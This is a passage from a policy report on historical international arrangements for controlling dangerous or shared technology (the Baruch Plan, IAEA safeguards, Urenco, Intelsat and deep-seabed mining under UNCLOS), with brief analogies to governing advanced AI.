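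The Soviet position shifted a little. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that his government seemed to oppose any verification. A month later, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported on 30 December that the commission had adopted its report containing the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

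### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that neither government wanted the plan to succeed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In Washington, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the United States should keep its bombs until there was an enforceable ban on war. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last for years because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry, but it tested a bomb in August 1949.

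Others blame Baruch. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto issue he was fighting over did not matter, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they chose, including by war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. Baruch had little room to compromise after telling the American public that the issue was vital.

Zaidi and Dafoe accept parts of both explanations but put more weight on the strategic problem. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secrets that the Soviet government considered essential to its survival. They doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have been enough.

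The explanation that blames Baruch personally seems the weakest of these. Dropping the veto clause would have removed one Soviet objection, but foreigners would still have controlled Soviet uranium and the Americans would still have disarmed last. Gromyko's recollection came much later and cannot show how Stalin would have answered a more generous offer, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time.

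### Atomic patents in the United States

American scientists spent much of 1946 arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this left them less time for the international plan. Congress settled the matter in August with the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also gave the government ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce them. The government thus held much the same position at home that the consultants had wanted the Authority to hold worldwide.

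The Act also changed what an inventor could own:

- **Weapons and production.** Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making atomic weapons or the material for them. Congress cancelled existing patents of this kind and promised their owners just compensation. An invention with other uses could still have a patent, but the owner could not enforce it against weapons work or production.
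- **Research.** An owner could not use a new patent to stop atomic research and development.
- **Peaceful uses.** Inventors could patent these in the ordinary way. But if an invention was essential to using atomic energy, the commission could declare the patent "affected with the public interest". Companies that the commission had licensed to work in the field could then use it for a reasonable royalty, whether or not the owner agreed.

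A Patent Compensation Board considered claims for royalties and compensation. It weighed how new and important the invention was, what it had cost to develop, and whether the government had paid for the research. The commission could also make awards to people whose inventions the law prevented them from patenting. In 1953 the government paid $300,000 for a patent on slowing neutrons, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome had obtained before the war.

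Congress took away inventors' right to exclude others but left them some of the income, which is close to the fair return that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recommend. This was easier because the government was almost the only customer and had paid for most of the research.

The 1946 rules gave companies little reason to invest in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them own and run reactors under licence, and narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful only in atomic weapons. Compulsory licensing remained for important peaceful inventions, at first only for patents that inventors applied for within the next five years. President Eisenhower had asked for compulsory licensing because the few companies that had worked on the government's programme might otherwise have used their head start to build a patent monopoly. Congress later extended the five-year period several times.

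### Technology in exchange for safeguards

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to hand over. Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute some of their uranium to an international agency, which would store and distribute it for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its statute allows it to hold nuclear material, but governments gave it very little and mostly supplied one another directly. It became an inspector and technical adviser instead of an owner. The IAEA later became a model for proposed international AI agencies.

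Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards (inspections, measurements and records) on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can help them are supposed to do so. The five countries that tested a weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals for the time being but must negotiate towards disarmament.

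Governments and companies therefore own the mines, plants and fuel, and the IAEA has only a right to check them. A member may lawfully enrich uranium, which Barnard and colleagues had listed as dangerous. In Europe, a company called Urenco does so with technology that governments control by treaty. Inspectors have to make sure that lawful plants are not serving an unlawful purpose, which is the problem Barnard and colleagues had tried to avoid.

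### How much the inspectors must detect

Nobody can account for every gram of nuclear material in a large plant, so the IAEA works with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It also sets a target time for inspectors to detect that this much is missing, based on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to detect a loss |
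|---|---|---|
| Plutonium already separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These goals determine how often inspectors need to visit. They need to check a store of unused highly enriched uranium about once a month, while once a year may be enough for ordinary reactor fuel. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals.

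Critics think the IAEA's significant quantities are too large, because a skilled designer could use less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, although the IAEA's 8 kg allows for material lost in manufacture. Measurement is a harder problem at the largest plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there have to rely on more than the accounts.

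The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. That is an average of two or three per location, whereas the consultants' estimate assigned 300 inspectors to one diffusion plant. The regular safeguards budget was around €150 million a year in the early 2020s. The head of the safeguards department expects the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power, so the agency will need more oversight capacity.

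Inspectors lost access to nuclear sites in Iran in 2025. By June the country had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, more than ten significant quantities. Then Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, and inspections stopped. In a letter of 30 July, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. In November the Director General told the IAEA board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but full inspections had not resumed (IAEA, 2025).

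### Members, outsiders and cheats

The IAEA (2025) reported that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by 30 June 2025. According to a summary of the agency's findings for 2024, republished by Energy Jobline (2025), only three of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons had yet to bring the required agreement into force. But for 92 states the agency could conclude only that declared material was still in peaceful use, and could not yet rule out undeclared material.

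India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Inspectors there check only particular plants and materials. Shared technology directly helped India's weapons programme, whose first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Several members of the treaty have cheated. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later.

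Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspection explains only part of this, since many countries that could have built a bomb had American protection or did not want the expense. The consultants were right that inspectors could miss a country determined to cheat, but too pessimistic in thinking a system without international ownership was hopeless.

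### The promised benefits

Many developing countries complain that they have honored their side of the bargain and received too little in return. The countries with nuclear weapons have kept them. IAEA members must pay for safeguards through their regular dues, but most of the agency's technical assistance depends on voluntary contributions. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment such as enrichment plants. In 2008 the group allowed nuclear trade with India, which gave a country outside the treaty one of the main rewards for joining it.

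The complaint about unequal treatment is convincing, but it is harder to say how far the technical help has fallen short, because the treaty promised no particular amount. The IAEA has helped poorer countries with cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control, but nuclear power remains concentrated in about thirty countries. The scientists whose advice Barnard and colleagues quoted had thought atomic energy would probably do more good as a research tool than as a source of power.

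Countries that rely on foreign nuclear fuel also worry that a supplier could cut them off for political reasons, but building their own enrichment plants would give them a possible route to a bomb. To make countries less likely to build such plants, the IAEA set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its first uranium in 2019. Governments and a private foundation backed by the investor Warren Buffett contributed about $150 million. The agency owns the fuel, about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for the first load of one large reactor. A country can buy from the bank at the market price if its normal supply fails and it has a full safeguards agreement with no unresolved violations. No country is known to have needed it.

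## Urenco and Intelsat: intellectual property under treaty control

The Atomic Development Authority would have taken uranium enrichment away from countries and companies. In 1970 three European governments chose a less drastic arrangement. Urenco could own enrichment technology and sell enrichment services for profit, but the governments had to agree unanimously before the technology went to any other country. By 2012 Urenco had almost 30% of the world enrichment market.

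In 1971 the members of Intelsat, an international organisation that owned communications satellites, agreed permanent rules for sharing a technology that was then mostly American. Satellites seemed much less dangerous than enrichment plants, so Intelsat could offer its service to every country and share many of the inventions behind it. For both Urenco and Intelsat, different parties owned the technology, had permission to use it, decided where it was deployed and received the income from it.

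### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing gas centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, which the UK Government published as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). They agreed to combine their work in joint companies in which each country would have an equal interest. Urenco is still owned in equal thirds, one by the British government, one by the Dutch government and one by two German electricity companies.

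The treaty created a Joint Committee in which each government has one vote. Decisions have to be unanimous, so any of the three can veto a proposal. The companies need the committee's consent to:

- send centrifuge information or equipment outside the three countries, or license anyone to use the technology there
- choose the site of a major plant
- change the joint companies' founding documents or membership.

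The committee also settles questions about secrecy and safeguards, and the companies must carry out its directives.

The governments also agreed not to exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start new commercial research must first offer the project to the joint company, and may go ahead alone only if the company has not accepted within four months. In return, the companies must do their best to fill every order from customers in the three countries. If an order requires a new plant and there isn't enough money to build it, they must still fill the order once the customer's country agrees to cover the shortfall.

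Each of the three countries kept the title to its existing patents and know-how but arranged a free licence for the joint company. A group with one expert from each government would compare how much each country's earlier work had contributed to the first joint plant design, and set a royalty as a percentage of the value of the plants built to that design. A country that had brought better technology would therefore earn more but would not get more votes.

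The joint company owns the inventions that come out of joint research. It must license them free of charge for work within the partnership. Other firms in the three countries can license them on reasonable commercial terms, but not for enriching uranium by centrifuge.

### Centrifuges as black boxes

By the early 2000s the French nuclear company Areva wanted Urenco's centrifuges to replace its own ageing technology. Urenco sold Areva half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), the subsidiary that developed and made its centrifuges, because it could not just give the design to a competitor. The European Commission (2004) reviewed the purchase under its merger rules because it ended Urenco's sole control of ETC.

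France and the three Almelo governments set the conditions in the Treaty of Cardiff, which the UK Government published as *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). ETC does the research and makes the machines. Urenco and Areva (succeeded by Orano) buy them and compete with each other to sell enrichment. Each may have as many centrifuges as it certifies it needs, but owning half of ETC does not entitle either company to see classified designs. A committee of the four governments supervises ETC, and again every decision must be unanimous.

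*Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the enrichment plants as "black boxes" because the firms that run them have no access to the technology inside. This arrangement allowed Urenco to open a plant in New Mexico in 2010 under a 1992 treaty with the United States. A few people at the American nuclear regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary did receive some of the design information, partly so that the regulator could check that the plant was safe.

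Another treaty, signed in Paris in 2011, covers any later American plants. The treaty, published in the UK Government's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), allows only peaceful, non-explosive uses. Centrifuge technology that enters the United States may leave only for the European partners it came from. The governments recorded that Urenco had licensed its original technology to ETC, so Urenco seems to have kept ownership of it even though ETC now controls the know-how.

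A black box, like structured access to an AI model, lets the customer use a technology without receiving its design. But the centrifuges are in the customer's country, where the government could seize them and take them apart. The Almelo partners have accepted that risk only with France and the United States, both allies that already had nuclear weapons.

### The Khan theft

The black box hides the design from people who operate the plants, but it would not have stopped Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands from 1972 for FDO, a contractor that helped develop the centrifuges.

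*Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021) summarises a British government file on the case. Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and could take documents home. Staff saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. The file contains conflicting accounts of his security clearance, but it is clearer that the treaty partners were supposed to approve access for anyone from a fourth country. A security officer never told them about Khan, and later had to retire because of it.

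After security concerns arose in 1975, Khan was no longer allowed to work on centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan that year and kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for more information. The Dutch radio programme Argos (2004) obtained a secret 1979 report which concluded that he could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges. He might also have seen drawings of the most modern model. People had long assumed that he had taken only outdated designs. In 2004 Khan admitted selling enrichment technology to other countries, as Breivik and Toft (2007) recount in *The A.Q. Khan network*. Hibbs and Rengifo name Libya and Iran among the countries whose secret programmes used it.

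The Treaty of Almelo required the partners to tell the Joint Committee without delay if they reasonably suspected a leak. According to Hansard (1979), the record of the British Parliament, the committee discussed the allegations about Khan in June 1979, four years after he had left. An MP asked the Prime Minister why the Dutch had taken so long to tell Britain. She replied that a Dutch inquiry had examined how well Dutch officials had understood the significance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980). By October 1979 the committee had agreed to monitor security more closely, with regular reports from all three countries.

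The governments' veto over transfers did not stop Khan, because nobody asked for their consent. The veto could work only if every contractor followed the rules and officials recognised that an employee with a clearance might still pass on nuclear technology. Stricter monitoring could make another theft less likely but could not recover what Khan had taken.

To build an enrichment plant, Pakistan needed parts as well as the drawings. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports a Dutch official's claim that Khan also gave Pakistan a list of Urenco's suppliers, which Pakistani agents used to buy parts through dummy companies. The British file mentions an order for 6,200 steel tubes. Tighter controls on such parts might have slowed the programme even after the drawings had leaked. A thief who copied an AI model's weights would have less to buy, since running the model takes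 only computing power.

### What the partners may do themselves

In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which Britain has had to get from the United States since it stopped making its own in 1962.

The Treaty of Almelo does not clearly prevent this. The International Panel on Fissile Materials explains in *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) that the treaty bars the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons but does not mention submarine fuel. The ban on using centrifuges outside the partnership covers only commercial use, so Britain could build a separate military plant. Because Britain already had nuclear weapons in 1970, the treaty alone would not stop it from using the technology to make more.

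Neither government committee has an explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a partner. The Netherlands, Germany or France could still block the supply by telling their representatives in ETC to vote against it. The Dutch government has indicated that it will not, telling its parliament that Urenco is obliged to cooperate and that, when the company was founded, Britain reserved the right to use the technology for national defence. By July 2026 Germany had made no public statement. The panel expects the project to go ahead, so the treaty has restrained outsiders more than it has restrained Britain, the nuclear-armed partner.

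The governments' control also affects what Urenco's shares are worth. In 2013 the British government and the German companies wanted to sell, and the Dutch government was willing to join them if the Almelo governments could approve buyers, take away shareholders' votes and dismiss directors who endangered security. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the other shareholders and some interested buyers warned that these conditions would deter investors. Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale would add little risk, because governments would still control the technology. As of 2026, the three blocks of shares remained in the partner countries.

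### Intelsat's American beginnings

The United States was well ahead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and had most of the rockets that could launch them. In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to set up a worldwide system with other countries. The company dated its founding to February 1963 (COMSAT, 1978).

Governments signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964, and they or their telecommunications companies signed a second one on finance and operations. The UK Government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) opens with a United Nations principle that satellite communication should be available to all nations without discrimination. Control was much less equal, since Comsat began with 61% of the shares and could not fall below 50.6% however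 many countries joined. Votes were allocated by share, so no important decision could pass without Comsat, which also managed the satellites.

Other countries accepted this arrangement because it was temporary and they could not have built a comparable system soon. It produced results quickly, with Intelsat's first satellite going into service between North America and Europe in 1965. But American firms won most of the contracts, and other members complained that their money was building up the American space industry. During talks on a permanent agreement, Britain argued that any prudent business should avoid depending on one supplier, according to *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

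The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) set the permanent rules, which took effect in February 1973. Intelsat became the owner of the satellites, which the members had owned jointly. Comsat stayed on as manager only until Intelsat's own staff could take over.

### How use determined shares, costs and votes

Under the 1971 rules, each member's investment share matched its share of the members' total use of the satellites. Intelsat measured use by the charges each member owed over the previous six months, and recalculated the shares every March. A member was a government or a telecommunications company that its government had chosen.

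Suppose that members together owe an average of $200,000 a day in charges, and country A owes $10,000 of that. Country B is the largest user, with 52%. The board has 21 governors, one of whom represents only A.

| For country A | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investment share | $10,000 out of $200,000 | 5% |
| Charges for a year's use | $10,000 × 365 | $3.65 million |
| Contribution if Intelsat needs $80 million for new satellites | 5% of $80 million | $4 million |
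| Payment if $50 million of revenue is left after running costs | 5% of $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Vote on the board | 5%, plus 0.6% from B's excess | 5.6% |

No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. Country B therefore loses 12 percentage points, and each of the other 20 governors gains 0.6. The $2.5 million payment returns part of the capital Country A has invested, with compensation for its use. Intelsat set that compensation close to world interest rates, with an allowance for risk.

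If A's use rose to 6% of the total by the following March, it would have to buy a larger share. With Intelsat's net assets valued at $300 million, the extra 1% would cost A $3 million, which would go to members whose shares had fallen. A member could ask for a smaller increase if others were willing to invest more. The minimum share was 0.05%, so the poorest member would have contributed $40,000 towards the $80 million.

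Only some kinds of use counted towards votes, mainly international calls and broadcasts, and comparable long-distance links within a country. If a fifth of A's use had been ordinary domestic traffic, its own vote would have been 4% instead of 5%, before the addition from B.

The board could approve an important proposal if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them supported it, or if all but three governors did, whatever their shares. With 40% of the votes, B could prevent a two-thirds majority, but it needed three other governors to block a decision under the second rule. Under the interim agreement, Comsat had been able to block decisions alone.

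Small members had some other protection. They could combine their shares to earn a seat on the board, and five or more from the same region could have a seat even if their combined share was too small. At most five seats could be filled this way. Each government also had one vote in the assembly, but the assembly dealt mainly with general policy, while the board ran the system and set the charges.

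### Inventions and access

Intelsat needed satellite technology from private contractors but did not need to own all of it. A contractor normally kept title to inventions it made under an Intelsat contract. Intelsat had the right to learn about these inventions without paying extra, and to let its members and firms in their countries use the inventions free of charge for Intelsat's satellites and the ground stations that worked with them.

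For any other purpose, a firm had to agree fair and reasonable terms with the inventor. A French manufacturer, for example, could use an American contractor's new antenna design on an Intelsat project without a fee, but would have to pay to use it in its own television satellite. Contractors therefore kept valuable patent rights. If Intelsat needed technology that a contractor already owned, members could use it only on reasonable terms, and only as far as the contractor had the right to license it. The board could make exceptions when a deal would otherwise have harmed Intelsat's interests.

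Countries could use Intelsat's satellite service without owning any part of Intelsat. Every user paid the same rate for the same type of use, including those in countries that had not joined. Intelsat could refuse ground stations that did not meet its technical standards, and it could not offer specialised services for military purposes.

### Why the owners agreed

| Right | Urenco and ETC | Intelsat, 1973–2001 |
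|---|---|---|
| Title to the technology | Partners kept their earlier patents; joint companies own later inventions | Intelsat owned the satellites; contractors usually owned the inventions |
| Permission to use it | Urenco and Orano run the centrifuges without seeing the design | Any country could use the satellites; firms in member countries could use the inventions on set terms |
| Authority over where it is deployed | Partner governments, unanimously, though weaker over a partner's military use | The board, by weighted vote, for Intelsat's own system |
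| Income | Shareholders, in three equal national blocks | Members, in proportion to use; contractors from their other licences |

Each of Urenco's founders gained access to the others' work, a market it could not easily have served alone, and a veto over where its own technology went. The promise of royalties made it easier for the country with the best designs to accept equal shares. Comsat gave up its majority in Intelsat but remained the largest investor, and American manufacturers kept their patents. Intelsat members with little technology got a service they could not have built, at the same price as everyone else.

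Urenco's small membership made unanimity practical, because three neighbouring governments with similar aims could agree on sites, exports and security rules. Even so, they failed to share a warning about Khan. More than fifty years later, the Dutch government's official entry for the treaty, Verdragenbank's *Collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*, still lists only three parties. Other countries can buy enriched uranium from Urenco, but they get no share of its profits and no say in its decisions.

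Intelsat could admit more than a hundred members because each new member gave the others another country they could call. Another country with centrifuge designs would have been a competitor to Urenco's partners and possibly a new nuclear power. Some proposals for sharing advanced AI among states borrow Intelsat's weighted voting, but the dangers of spreading AI may be more like those of spreading centrifuge designs.

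### The privatisation of Intelsat

Intelsat's members had hoped for a single global system, but the treaty gave them no power to enforce one. If a country planned its own international satellites, the assembly could only make recommendations. The United States began to approve private competitors in the 1980s, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. Many of the telecommunications companies that owned Intelsat had become private businesses and wanted shares they could sell. In 2000 Congress passed a law to restrict Intelsat's American business if it did not privatise.

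In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company, and the members received shares in it. Private equity firms bought the company in 2005. It entered bankruptcy protection in 2020, and the Luxembourg operator SES bought it in 2025.

A small intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, remained to make sure the company kept serving the whole world, including poor countries that depended on its satellites. ITSO owns no satellites, but its member states kept a claim to the frequencies registered for Intelsat's original orbital positions, which they call their "Common Heritage". The company may use these frequencies as long as it meets its public obligations.

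In its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026), ITSO warned that several of these positions had been lost. ITSO's members had amended the treaty to protect the frequencies if the company gave them up, misused them or went bankrupt. Four days before the amendment took effect, the national authority responsible for one position asked to cancel that position's registration.

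## The deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind

The seabed outside every country's jurisdiction is common heritage in the strict legal sense, whereas ITSO's members use "Common Heritage" loosely for a claim to radio frequencies. Companies mainly want the seabed's polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that form there over millions of years and contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt.

In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed sharing this wealth before the few countries able to reach it divided it among themselves. The idea became part of a treaty, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, in 1982. The treaty came into force in 1994, but by late 2026 nobody had mined the international seabed commercially, so there was no mining revenue to share.

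### Who owns the seabed and its minerals

The convention calls the international seabed "the Area". Under the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, all rights in the Area's minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica acts on mankind's behalf. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no company may take possession of it. Member states must not recognise any attempt to do either.

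Nodules on the seabed therefore cannot be bought or sold. A miner that lifts them lawfully owns them, because the convention transfers title when the minerals are recovered (United Nations, 1982). To mine, a company needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the Authority. The contract gives the company the exclusive right to one site, and the Authority cannot cancel it at will. The company can use the site and earn income from it, while the Authority manages the Area and may inspect any mining installation there.

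In return, the company would pay the Authority. Under the original terms, it could choose either a charge on the metal it produced or a lower charge plus a share of its profits. The first option was 5% of the metal's market value for ten years and 12% after that, so a company producing $500 million of metal a year would have paid $25 million a year at first and $60 million later. The Authority's 36-member Council would recommend how to share the money, and its Assembly, where every member has one vote, would decide. Both had to give particular weight to the needs of developing countries.

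### Reserved sites, technology transfer and production ceilings

Developing countries wanted to take part in mining as well as receive money from it. Part XI, the convention's chapter on the seabed, was meant to let countries without ships or surveys take part.

Each applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data on both. The Authority then chose one part to reserve. Because the applicant did not know which part it would keep, it had good reason to divide the area fairly, and the Authority got a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

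The Authority could mine the reserved site through the Enterprise, its own mining company, which member states would help to finance. Developing countries could apply for the site if the Enterprise decided not to mine it.

The Enterprise would also need equipment and know-how. If it could not buy suitable technology on the open market on reasonable terms, the Authority could require a contractor to license its own. If someone else owned the technology, the contractor could use it in the Area only after obtaining the owner's written promise to license it to the Enterprise too. The owner would receive a commercial price, with arbitration if the parties disagreed about it. The licensing duties would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Developing countries mining a reserved site could sometimes claim the same help.

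Part XI also limited how much could be mined from the seabed, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land and exported them. The ceiling equalled all the growth in the trend of world nickel consumption over the five years before seabed mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If the trend stood at 1 million tonnes before those five years, 1.2 million just before mining began, and 1.5 million in the year a company wanted to mine, the ceiling for that year would be 380,000 tonnes: the first 200,000 tonnes of growth plus 60% of the next 300,000.

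| Part of the calculation | Nickel, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Growth before mining began | 200,000 |
| 60% of the 300,000 tonnes of growth since | 180,000 |
| Ceiling for all seabed mines | 380,000 |
| Amount reserved for the Enterprise's first production | 38,000 |
| Left for other miners | 342,000 |

No operation could receive permission for more than 46,500 tonnes a year, so the ceiling would have left room for seven operations of the largest permitted size. The ceiling was to last up to 25 years.

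### Why industrial countries refused

The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to four, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and several western European governments abstained. President Reagan had already listed his conditions for a treaty. According to The American Presidency Project, he wanted no compulsory transfer of private technology, no funding for national liberation movements, and no amendments that could bind the United States without the Senate's consent. He also wanted a decision-making role that reflected countries' interests and financial contributions.

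In July Reagan said that the convention did not meet American objectives for seabed mining. Negotiators from more than 150 countries had by then been working on it for over a decade (Reagan Library, 1982). Britain liked the parts on navigation and pollution, but a minister told Parliament that the provisions on seabed mining and technology transfer were "not acceptable" (Hansard, 1982).

The convention gave them several reasons to worry. A company would have had to license its equipment to the Enterprise, a competitor financed by governments. Industrial countries would have helped pay for the Enterprise, but each would have had only one of the 36 votes on the Council. And if a later review conference could not agree, three-quarters of the members could have changed the mining system for everyone.

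*The Law of the Sea Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objected to the principle of common heritage itself. It argued that property should belong to those who take risks to find resources and mix their labour with them. Reagan's conditions were narrower and allowed for an international system on different terms.

The objection to the production ceiling was strong, because limiting production would have protected existing mines, including those in rich countries, and reduced the revenue available to share. The technology rules are harder to judge. They promised owners a fair price, but an inventor who did not want to sell to the Enterprise might reasonably fear that an arbitrator would set the price too low.

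### What the 1994 Agreement changed

By the early 1990s the Cold War was over, and commercial mining still looked distant. Governments negotiated new terms so that industrial countries would join the convention. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) contains these terms and overrides the convention wherever the two conflict.

| | 1982 convention | After the 1994 Agreement |
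|---|---|---|
| Reserved site | The applicant surveys two sites and the Authority reserves one | Kept, but the company that surveyed the site gets the first chance at a joint venture there |
| Enterprise | Member states help to fund its first mine | No duty to fund it, and it must begin through joint ventures |
| Technology | Contractors must license it if the Enterprise cannot buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys on the open market or through joint ventures; the Authority may ask contractors to help |
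| Production | Ceiling based on nickel demand | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Payments | Treaty sets the rates | Authority sets them within the range charged for mining on land |

A company that surveyed a reserved site can now apply to mine it if the Enterprise has not applied after 15 years, provided the company offers the Enterprise a partnership. The Enterprise has not yet mined anything. The 1994 Agreement let the Authority's staff carry out the Enterprise's early duties, such as studying metal markets.

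The Agreement also gave industrial countries more power in the Council. Four large consumers of the metals form one voting group, four of the largest investors in seabed mining form another, and four major exporters form a third. Developing countries form a larger fourth group. If consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the Council, and a majority in any one group can block it. Three countries in a group of four can therefore stop a proposal that the other 33 members support. The Agreement guarantees the United States a seat if it joins, because it had the largest economy in 1994.

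Early investors received favourable treatment too. A company counted as financially and technically qualified if its government certified that the company had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (1994) notes that Russia abstained from the vote to adopt the Agreement because it thought the provisions for early investors favoured the United States.

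Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention. Developing countries gave up compulsory technology transfer and guaranteed funding for the Enterprise without securing American membership. They kept the ban on ownership, the reserved sites and the promise to share revenue.

### The unfinished mining code

Existing rules allow companies to explore the Area, and the Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Commercial mining is on hold until a "mining code" settles environmental standards, payments and inspection. The lack of a code limits deployment, since companies have collected nodules in trials but cannot start selling the metal under the Authority's system.

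However, under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan using the treaty's general principles. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, made such a request in 2021. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline for those rules, and governments disagree about whether the clause would force it to approve an application.

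Once the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, it is difficult for the Council to reject it. Rejection requires a two-thirds vote, including a majority in every voting group, so two members of a group of four could save the plan. If the Council does not act within 60 days, the plan is normally approved. These rules give investors some certainty, but they leave the Council little power to stop a plan when it is unsure about the environmental effects.

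In March 2026 the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, said she wanted to finish the code by the end of the year, partly because of American plans to mine outside it. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* quotes a campaigner who counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements. *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists among them how to share the benefits, who would be liable for damage and how to pay for environmental harm. The Council met again from 13 to 24 July and put off the rules, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Assembly then ended its meeting without agreement and postponed a review of whether the Authority was doing its job.

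By then, more than 45 countries wanted a pause in deep-sea mining, according to a count by the conservation group WWF reported in blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). Supporters include Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom. They want scientists to establish the effects on the marine environment first, because machines that collect nodules could destroy habitats and raise clouds of sediment. A Cook Islands campaigner quoted by Grist fears that the sediment would smother plankton and so harm the fish that people eat.

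Other governments want the code finished so that mining can begin. Nauru sponsors a mining company and hopes to earn money from it. China, which holds several exploration contracts, has resisted adding a pause on mining to the Assembly's agenda. Supporters of mining say the world needs the metals for batteries and defence. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to be the first to mine, also claims that collecting nodules does less damage than mining on land.

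That comparison does not settle whether to start mining now. Nodules take millions of years to form, so miners cannot restore the habitat if the forecasts prove wrong. The Authority would also need enough inspectors and instruments to detect damage several kilometres down in time to stop it. A delay costs Nauru income it was counting on, but if mining went ahead under a code without reliable inspection, everyone would bear the environmental risk of providing that income.

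### Mining under American law

The United States does not accept that a company needs the Authority's permission. Under its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license Americans to explore and mine in international waters. The government regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and does not claim to own the seabed.

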